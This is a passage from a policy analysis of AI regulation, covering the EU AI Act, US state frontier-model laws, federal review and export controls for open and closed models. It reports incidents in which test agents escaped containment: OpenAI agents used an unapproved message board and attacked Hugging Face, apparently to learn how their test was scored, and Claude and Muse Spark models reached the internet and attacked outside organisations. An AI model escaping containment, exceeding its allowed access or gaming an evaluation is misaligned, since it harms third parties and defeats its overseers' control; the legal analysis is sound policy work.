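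OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using agents that were supposed to have no internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the website that distributes AI models. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. METR, an independent evaluator, relied heavily on AI to read the large volume of records, which were missing a small part of the activity.

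According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, about a week after the attack began, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of the damage, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

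This is a hard case for the AI Act because the duties for general-purpose models generally depend on a developer placing the model on the market. OpenAI had not published the internal model's weights or sold access to it. OpenAI ran the model on its own infrastructure, so it had the powers that make hosted models easier to control, but it did not use them in time. The harm also came from testing before release, which is one of the main ways to make AI safer.

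### Can the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

The Act has two research exemptions. One covers AI that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Their purpose is sensible, since a university shouldn't have to prepare regulatory documents before every experiment. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the exemptions put tests like OpenAI's beyond the Act's reach.

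The Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents reached real servers, but in the Act "real-world conditions" refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a closed test. A court might not accept that an accidental escape turned the closed test into a real-world one.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines ways to bring unreleased models within the Act. The most persuasive one relies on the company's own use of the model. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service when it supplies that system for its own use in the EU. A recital adds that if the company has built its own model into the system, the model counts as being on the market. An AI company whose European staff use an internal coding agent might therefore have duties for the underlying model, even if no customer ever has access to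 it.

The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission similarly says that the rules can cover internal processes that are essential to such a service or affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, discusses the July incident and warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

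This argument is stronger for a coding assistant that employees use every day than for a model being tested. Pistillo concludes that research and testing before a company starts using a model internally arguably fall outside the Act. So the answer for OpenAI's model may depend on whether its employees, particularly those in Europe, were also using it for work.

Another argument relies on models that OpenAI had already released. A developer has to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land quotes them, the life cycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the main stage of training, and includes the developer's later work on the model. If the internal model came from the same run as one on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that both are versions of a single model. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable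 in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not show that they shared a training run. The Commission would have a simpler case for any tested model that was itself on sale in the EU. Its guidelines are not legally binding, however, so a court could disagree.

If neither argument succeeds, a developer that publishes a fairly weak model would have more duties under the Act than one that tests a far more dangerous model privately. A duty to contain models during tests would be unusually neutral, because open-weight and closed developers both control their weights before release and could keep their test agents off the internet. The duty would need to be limited to models that could do serious damage outside the test, or it would burden thousands of harmless experiments.

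### Where do the Commission's inquiries stand?

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information but had not opened a formal investigation of either. Anthropic was involved because its Claude model had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations.

Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether those models ran in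 environments they couldn't break out of.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It asked, too, about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's sources said formal proceedings could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission might then focus on whether each company had properly considered what its test agents could do, rather than on whether the test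 was research.

That approach still depends on connecting the failure to a model the Act covers. Timing could cause another dispute because the Hugging Face break-in happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, although the duties already applied to new models.

### What did Singapore gain by naming agents?

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidelines specifically for organisations that use agents. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and access to data before deploying it, and to decide which actions, such as payments or anything hard to undo, need a person's approval. It also covers testing, monitoring and user training.

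The owner of the Ghent workshop would find this framework more useful than the AI Act. To follow it, the owner would probably put a limit on the card, approve large orders and keep the agent out of the payroll system. The advice applies to both downloaded and hosted models, and it addresses the deployer, whose choices Meyers and colleagues think the Act neglects.

By naming agents, the framework offers practical detail that the Act's general definitions lack. But it is only guidance and creates no enforceable duty, so a workshop in Singapore could give an agent full access to its bank account without breaking any legal obligation under the framework.

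Naming agents also raises the question of what counts as one. The Commission notes that people use the term inconsistently. Suppose the workshop had a spreadsheet that used a model every night to decide whether to reorder glue, then placed the order automatically. Readers of voluntary guidance don't need to decide whether that is an agent, because they can take whatever advice seems useful. But if a law imposed fines, companies would have a reason to argue about the definition or design products that fell just outside it.

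The American E-SIGN Act avoided much of this problem by defining "electronic agents" by function, roughly as automated means of acting without a person reviewing each action at the time. A law could similarly require a spending limit for any software that can make payments without a person's approval. That rule would cover both the workshop's purchasing agent and its spreadsheet, regardless of what they were called.

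## How do American rules treat open and closed models?

The United States has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. Safety duties for the most powerful models come mainly from three states, while the federal government has used voluntary testing and export controls. The state laws make almost no distinction based on how a developer releases a model, whereas federal policy often does and tends to be more lenient towards open weights.

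### The shutdown duty that California rejected

California nearly enacted a milder version of the 24-hour clause. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them.

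An open-weight developer could therefore have complied by switching off its own servers, without shutting down copies that other people had downloaded. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, had promised this limit while the legislature was debating it, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report from the time.

Because of the limit, everyone could comply with the duty, but the duty gave little protection against misuse of open weights.

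The bill partly filled this gap by requiring companies that run large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who were training or running models. But the requirement applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a downloaded copy takes far less.

### Responsibility for other people's copies

For open-weight developers, the bill's harder duties concerned derivatives, which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some retrained copies. Before releasing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent it and its derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

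Under SB 1047, anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became a developer with the same duties as the original one. Anyone below either threshold had none of these duties, which *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents as protection for open source. A hospital that trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of medical records would have used about 1/12,000 of the threshold amount of computation.

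This protected the hospital but left the original developer responsible for anticipating small modifications. If somebody had spent $1,000 removing a model's safeguards, then used it to shut down a power grid and caused $600 million of damage, a court would have had to decide whether the developer took reasonable care before publishing the weights. If the developer had not, the penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. A licence that shifted this liability to whoever downloaded the model would have been void.

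The bill's wording made even this uncertain. Read literally, the bill counted a retrained copy as a derivative only if the retraining cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap retraining that can remove safeguards. The drafters presumably didn't intend that.

Critics thought these duties would discourage open release. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected to making developers liable for what others did with their models, as quoted in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*.

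Reasonable care does not require a guarantee of safety, so an open-weight developer could have defended itself by showing that it had tested how people might alter the model. But under the bill, courts would have considered whether a developer's precautions were worse than those for comparably powerful models. If most of those models were hosted, with monitoring and account controls, an open release could have looked careless, and hosting could have become the standard even though the bill never mentioned it.

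The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), so no court had to decide what reasonable care required.

### Three states with nearly the same law

A year later California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which is reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, says the amended Act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

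In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits and several other duties start in 2028. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have created a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in these states as well as elsewhere.

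All three laws apply to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties are only for large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million:

| Duty | Which frontier developers? | Effect on an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, such as its intended uses | All | Much the same as for a host |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Covers only incidents the developer learns about |
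| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Large | The developer can fit the plan to an open release |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments when releasing a model | Large | Much the same, but publication is hard to reverse |
| Report on risks from using models internally | Large | The same as for a host |
| Pay for an annual independent audit (Illinois only) | Large | The audit covers the developer's compliance, not other people's copies |

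The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This definition covers both downloads and APIs without naming either. None of the laws exempts open-weight models.

None of them contains a shutdown duty either. A California Assembly committee's analysis of a July 2025 draft of SB 53 describes a weaker requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, but the legislature left that out too.

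The state laws are fairly neutral because they mainly require developers to assess risks and publish what they plan to do about them. They count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer's actions need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so a large open-weight developer has to consider what strangers might do with its model, including after they remove its safeguards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), an earlier version of New York's law was narrower and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

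But these laws don't set a level of risk at which a developer must keep its weights private. A large developer could probably comply while releasing a model with weak safeguards, as long as it described them honestly and followed its own plan. SB 1047 would have been harder on open weights partly because it would have stopped some releases.

### Must a developer guard weights it plans to publish?

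SB 53 requires large developers to cover in their plans how they secure "unreleased model weights" against theft and tampering. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, uses the same phrase. Illinois also kept the phrase, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU AI Act requires developers to protect the weights of the riskiest models, which makes little sense once a developer has published them. The state laws avoid this problem by covering only "unreleased" weights, so the duty ends on publication.

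Guarding the weights before publication still matters. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and plans to publish it in June. A thief who copies the weights in April gets them before the developer has finished testing the model or added safeguards. The developer might also decide after testing not to publish the model, but the thief would already have the weights.

For a hosted model, the duty to secure unreleased weights lasts as long as the weights stay private. The laws don't define "unreleased", but the word most naturally covers these weights, because customers who buy access get the model's answers and not its weights. A host may therefore have to pay for security for years, while a developer that publishes an equally dangerous model can stop on the day of release. Until then, the law would require that developer to have a plan to protect the weights from theft, even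 if it could lawfully publish them the next day.

### Incidents that the developer never sees

California gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent danger to life must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

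The deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so an open-weight developer doesn't break the law by failing to report something it never heard about. This is fair to the developer, but officials will probably learn less about downloaded models. Members of the public can also file reports, so a hospital running its own copy could report an accident to the state, but it doesn't have to.

One part of the definition of a critical safety incident assumes that the developer still monitors the model. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. This clause would not apply if a downloaded model deceived the hospital running it, although another might if someone was hurt. Legislators could fix this by adding "or user", as they already did in the law's provision on models that evade control.

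In a signing statement quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said a report about a model modified by an unrelated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The amending bill omits that sentence, but it lets large developers argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm.

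### Companies and models outside the state laws

DWT notes that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them. A cloud company that rents out an open-weight model might have logs of an attack that the law doesn't require it to report. The model's developer might be required to report the attack but not have the logs. When a company hosts a model it developed, it has both the logs and the duty to report.

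The compute threshold also leaves out many open-weight models. It is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the EU's rules cover Llama 3.1 405B but these states' laws don't. Meta would have had to train it on more than two and a half times as much text to reach the states' threshold.

California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in SB 53 that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. It is instructed to keep them aimed at frontier models and developers, so an update might not cover a cheaper model that is months behind but still dangerous.

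### A repair to California's age-check law

California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which caused trouble for volunteer-run versions of Linux, shows how legislators can correct a mistaken assumption about control. The law requires operating system providers to ask for users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Slater adds that it seemed to make people responsible for code they had contributed to someone else's system, so a volunteer who had fixed a printer driver might have had to worry about age checks.

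A bill called AB 1856 would fix this. It would clarify that the law applies to complete consumer products rather than their components, and would exclude freely modifiable software. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill 39–0 on 26 August and the Assembly approved the Senate's changes 69–0 the next day. At the end of August it still needed the governor's signature.

The exclusion may be too broad. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that it applies to any entity that distributes a qualifying operating system "or application". Microsoft and Google could therefore try to use it, even though they have the account systems that the law was written for. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the change but says it is unclear what happens when a company builds an open-source operating system into a commercial product.

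The bill treats a software licence as a sign that the distributor lacks central control. That is often right, but a company could sell laptops with an open-source system and still require every customer to have an account. Excluding distributors that don't run user accounts would better match the reason for the exclusion. The same mistake in an AI law would be more serious. If publishing any open-weight model exempted a developer, a large company could release a tiny model and claim the exemption for its most powerful hosted model.

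### The federal testing framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. It led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews certain powerful models for cybersecurity risks before release. The administration finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it.

Outsiders know the scope of the White House AI vetting plan only from press reports. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three unnamed people who said the plan would focus on leading American models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and would not apply to open-weight ones. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says the exemption covers open-weight models made by American companies.

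These reports give no official reason for the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models don't yet match the best American closed ones, and that the administration wants to reduce security risks without regulating so heavily that the country loses the AI race to China. One reasonable argument for starting with the most capable models is that, if open-weight models trail by several months, testing a closed model gives officials early warning of what people will later be able to download.

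But the lag is an average, and an exemption for all open weights would still apply if an American company released the weights of a model that led the field. Review before release also matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because a host can still restrict its model if the government finds a problem later. Exempting only models that trail the frontier would fit the capability argument better than exempting all open weights.

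Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy strengthens the largest laboratories. Hess reported in August that the White House had no plans to release it, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

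Even an exempt developer has reason to read the framework, because it can't be sure that it is exempt. Suppose a company offers a model through its API for two weeks and then publishes the weights. Officials might treat that as a closed release followed by an open one, or as an open release from the start. A start-up that wasn't invited to the White House meetings would have to guess which, whereas a company that attended could ask.

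The federal government may also weaken the state laws. DWT reports that another executive order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". If the challenges succeeded and Congress didn't replace the state laws, the country could lose duties that cover both open and closed models and keep a voluntary review that reportedly covers only closed ones.

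### When is access to a model an export?

Export controls restrict sending certain technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners, but they usually don't apply to already published software or information that anyone can obtain freely. Requiring a licence to send a foreign customer a file that anyone can download would achieve little, and requiring permission to publish would raise free speech problems. As a result, a developer might need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign company but not to publish them.

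The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, kept this distinction. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to much of the world, but it excluded open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before most of its requirements were due to apply.

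Guarding closed weights made sense for safety, since they generally belonged to the most capable models and anyone who obtained them could use the model without the host's controls. But a developer could have avoided the rule by publishing its weights, which would have made the same model available to many more people.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted the use of a hosted service. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

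A bank in Chicago, for example, might send all its employees' requests through one account. Anthropic could see that the customer was an American bank, but not whether the employee making a request was American. Whether this counts as an export is also debatable, because the bank receives the model's answers but not its weights.

The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said the ability that worried officials was widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse it, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders. In July, technology companies made a similar argument in an open letter defending open weights.

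The day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American AI. Hugging Face's investigators later used GLM-5.2 to examine the July break-in because American closed models had refused to analyse the attacker's code. This shows that customers who lose a hosted model may turn to one that no government can switch off. The restriction may still have been useful, since GLM-5.2 was still months behind the best closed models at hacking.

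The order worked because Anthropic still controlled the models. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the government could not have removed it from use so quickly, and the usual exclusion for published software might have protected it. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models if officials apply them at the right points in the supply chain. An obvious candidate is the hardware needed to run large models, although small models need much less of it.

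### Which American rules are neutral?

The table rates each rule on whether it names a technology or form of release, and whether it burdens one form more than another that poses the same risk.

| Rule | Neutral in wording? | Neutral in effect? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's shutdown duty (vetoed) | Yes | Mostly, because it covered only what each developer controlled |
| SB 1047's derivative duties (vetoed) | Yes | Doubtful, because they were harder for open-weight developers |
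| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Yes | Mostly |
| California's age-check law, as passed in 2025 | Yes | No |
| The same law with AB 1856's changes | No | Closer, though the exclusion may be too broad |
| Federal testing framework, as reported | No | No |
| Export exclusion for published software | Yes | No, because it favours open weights |
| January 2025 export rule (rescinded) | No | No |
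| June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | No | Probably not |

Two of these judgements depend on facts that are hard to establish. SB 1047's derivative duties would have been neutral in effect if the extra burden on open-weight developers had matched the extra danger of releasing a model they could not recall. Such a match is plausible for a model able to shut down a power grid, but less so for one that merely cost $100 million to train. The June order would be easier to defend if Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could do serious harm that no other available model could. Anthropic denied this, but it had an interest in getting its models back on sale.

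## Is one safety test for open and closed models neutral?

American technology companies argued about this question in July 2026, although most headlines were about a possible ban. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July. Within days, there were reports that the Trump administration might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and a White House adviser then accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models.

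On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter against such restrictions. Microsoft's updated copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 companies and groups as signatories. They argue that open weights make AI cheaper, free customers from depending on one supplier and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified copies are hard to trace. But they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to respond to demonstrated harms instead of assuming that closed models are safer.

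The letter also asks for "targeted" measures instead of "sweeping restrictions", but only in a passage about distillation. The signatories don't say whether governments should test models before release.

Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He also welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from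 start-ups and universities.

The two texts are closer than the coverage suggested. Neither supports a ban, and both say that decisions should rest on evidence. They disagree most clearly about whether openness makes AI safer. The signatories think it does, because more people can find flaws and develop safeguards. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years to develop.

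### Who would gain?

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has released no open-weight ones, as Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) points out. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

On the other side, Nvidia sells chips that run both open and closed models, cloud companies can rent out computers to run free models, and start-ups want something cheap to build on. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). They were supporting potential competitors, but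 they gave up little by signing because the letter doesn't oppose testing. Their absence had also begun to attract attention.

Critics of the closed-model companies, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape safety rules that keep competitors out. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that these companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open weights. That is a good reason to ask what a model would have to do to pass a test, though it doesn't make the test unfair. Anthropic's statement doesn't specify what passing would require.

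### What could "the same test" mean?

Giving two models the same test could mean using the same procedure, requiring the same pass mark, or setting the same limit on the harm they may cause after release.

Testers can make results comparable by giving every model the same tasks, tools and time. For example, they might ask each one to break into 100 simulated hospital networks. But someone still has to decide which safeguards to leave on. Testing each model as its developer supplies it would make the downloadable model look safer than it is. The hosted model would have its filters and the download would have its refusal training, but criminals can remove that training from a download.

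Alternatively, testers could switch off the safeguards on both versions and apply the same limit. Suppose the limit is 20 of the 100 networks and the model breaks into 30. It fails in both forms, even if a host could catch nearly everyone who tried to misuse it. With a limit of 40, it would pass in both forms, even though nobody could stop criminals from using the download. A single limit is likely to be too strict for hosts or too lenient for downloads.

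The remaining option is to permit the same level of risk for open and closed models. A regulator would estimate how much harm a model would do if its developer released it in a particular way, counting only the safeguards that would still work after release. This option comes closest to neutrality in effect because it limits the harm itself.

### How one model can pass and fail

Suppose criminals would use a new model to attempt 1,000 attacks on hospitals a year, and 3% of unblocked attempts would succeed. The regulator allows a release only if it expects at most five successful attacks a year. These numbers are invented.

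| | Hosted | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts each year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts the host blocks | 950 | 0 |
| Attempts that go ahead | 50 | 1,000 |
| Expected successful attacks | 1.5 | 30 |
| Result with a limit of 5 | Pass | Fail |

The weights are identical, but the model fails as a download because the regulator can't count the host's monitoring.

A fair calculation would also include the risk that someone steals the host's weights. If there is a 5% chance that a thief copies them at the start of the year and publishes them, the expected number of attacks attributed to the hosted model rises from 1.5 to about 2.9. Above a chance of about 12%, the hosted model fails the test too. A regulator that tested open and closed models but ignored security at the closed laboratories would favour hosts.

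The result also depends heavily on how much misuse the host blocks. If it blocked 80% instead of 95%, 200 attempts would go ahead and six would succeed, so the hosted model would fail the test even without a theft. Hosts have the best data on how much they block, but they also have an obvious reason to be optimistic, like the German banks that estimated their own borrowers' chances of default.

### The case for equal risk

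The best argument for judging both forms by the same permitted risk is that a developer cannot undo the release of its weights. Suppose the regulator wrongly estimated that 3% of unblocked attempts succeed, and the true figure is 15%. If the host switches the model off after three months, criminals will have carried out about two successful attacks. With the download, they could carry out 150 a year until hospitals improve their defences. A regulator that is unsure of its estimates therefore has a reason, unrelated to any dislike of openness, to leave a larger margin for error with downloads.

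Amodei writes that testing should establish whether open models pose a greater risk, and that nobody should decide this in advance. He is right that regulators should test a model's abilities and how easily people can remove its safeguards. But a developer can't recall published weights, as Amodei himself says. Regulators don't need a test to establish that, and they have to take it into account before they see any results.

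MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that it makes no sense to excuse Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 from the same tests as its closed predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, because Meta planned to publish the newer model's weights. Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly, and it then altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy also criticises the White House for reportedly leaving open weights out of its review.

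The Muse Spark example works well because it concerns a model that misbehaves without anyone wanting it to. Most people who download a model don't want it to attack other companies, so they have no reason to remove its safeguards. The same test procedure and pass mark can therefore suit both open and closed models. Deliberate misuse is different because a criminal will remove any safeguards that get in the way. One law could reasonably set a common pass mark for accidents and a common limit on risk for misuse.

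MacCarthy also answers the objection that testing safeguards is pointless if people can remove them. He says customers can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, by fine-tuning it. This is true, but a company that hosts a model can inspect or refuse a fine-tuning job on its own servers, whereas the developer of a downloaded model may never learn that someone has fine-tuned it.

### Could the test become a ban?

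MacCarthy acknowledges that mandatory tests would need a ban on releasing models that fail, because otherwise developers could release them anyway. The ban might cover most of the best open-weight models. In the example, a downloadable model passes only if no more than 0.5% of attempts succeed. A host that blocks 95% of attempts can offer a model that would otherwise have a success rate of 10%, twenty times as high. Companies that sell closed models could then keep selling their best ones, while everyone else would be limited to much weaker downloads.

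This is the strongest form of the complaint against Anthropic's proposal, though Anthropic has not proposed these numbers or said that a downloadable model must match a host's monitoring. Techdirt wrote in a headline that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good", meaning open-weight models. Even if a rule never mentions open weights, a developer could run every required test and find that only a hosted service can pass. The EU's signature conditions, which described public-key cryptography without naming it, had a similar effect, but only on an optional benefit.

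*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the proposal defensible in principle but harder on a small open-source team than on a rich laboratory. It supports a threshold based on capability, with smaller developers exempt, but says AI laboratories should not set that threshold alone. It also describes work that needs open weights, such as analysing confidential documents that must not leave a firm's own computers. Hosted models also regularly refuse some authorised security testing, even when the tester has a contract and written permission.

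Such uses belong in the calculation. If hospitals can use a downloaded model to find their own weaknesses, fewer attacks will succeed, and the 3% might fall to 2%. The download in the example would still lead to 20 successful attacks and fail the test, but a less capable model might pass. The letter's signatories have a stronger case here for hacking than for biology. A hospital can install a software fix in a day, but a defence against a disease can take far longer. Amodei gives the example of the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

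In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that restricting open models would protect a few American firms from competition and from the consequences of their own poor security. He would rather make hosts police their APIs, since they can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which he cites, supports tougher rules for closed laboratories and shows why a regulator shouldn't assume that a host will block 95% of misuse, but it doesn't show that a downloadable model is as safe as a hosted one. Policing APIs also wouldn't stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model on their own machine.

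MacCarthy thinks even a ban on published weights could work, because most people would need a site like Hugging Face to find them or a cloud company to run them, and American law can reach both. This argument is more convincing for very large models than for ones that fit on a laptop. Once one person has a small model, they can pass it on without either kind of company.

### Marginal risk

So far, the example assumes criminals would have no other model to use. But they can often choose another, so defenders of open weights prefer to ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already available.

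The idea shaped American policy in 2024. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) describes a report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether openness created risks beyond those of proprietary models. The agency concluded that the government should monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. Ramaswamy and Perault write for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the July letter. The agency was also assessing much weaker models, so its conclusion provides little evidence about those of late 2026.

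Suppose criminals in the example can already download an older model that lets them succeed in 2.8% of attempts, or 28 attacks a year. If the developer publishes the new model and they all switch, the total rises to 30. The release adds only two attacks, so it passes the test, although it failed when the regulator counted all 30.

A regulator should then judge hosted models in the same way. Take the host that blocks only 80% of attempts. Six attacks would succeed through its service, which is above the limit. But most of those attackers would otherwise have used the older download:

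| | Hosted, 80% blocked | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks with the new model | 6 | 30 |
| Successful attacks with the older model | 22.4 | 0 |
| Total | 28.4 | 30 |
| Added to the original 28 | 0.4 | 2 |

If the regulator judged downloadable models by marginal risk but hosted models by total risk, it would allow the downloadable release, which adds two attacks, and forbid the hosted one, which adds 0.4. That would be as unfair to hosts as ignoring theft would be to open-weight developers.

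The comparison also has to use the capabilities that criminals can actually get. Anyone with a credit card may be able to buy access to a powerful hosted model, but they can use its dangerous abilities only to the extent that its safeguards fail. So a developer shouldn't be able to justify publishing an equally powerful model by pointing to the hosted one.

A marginal risk test can miss harm that builds up when many developers release models one after another. If each release adds four attacks a year, every release passes, but after ten releases there are 40 more attacks a year, and no single developer caused most of them. A regulator could prevent this by measuring added risk from a fixed date or by also limiting the total, but a limit on the total would punish a careful developer for what others had already published.

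It also makes the rule depend on the least cautious developer. Once a foreign laboratory publishes a dangerous model, a comparable American one adds little risk, and forbidding it would mostly hurt American developers. This reasoning is sensible, but it rewards whoever publishes second. If regulators in every country refused to allow the first dangerous open-weight release, the baseline might not change for years, and a seemingly short delay for open-weight developers could become a lasting ban. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it faces the same danger.

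### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

In the United States, a test that is fair to both open and closed models might still be lawful only for closed ones. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. A law that made developers pass a test before releasing weights could look like such a rule.

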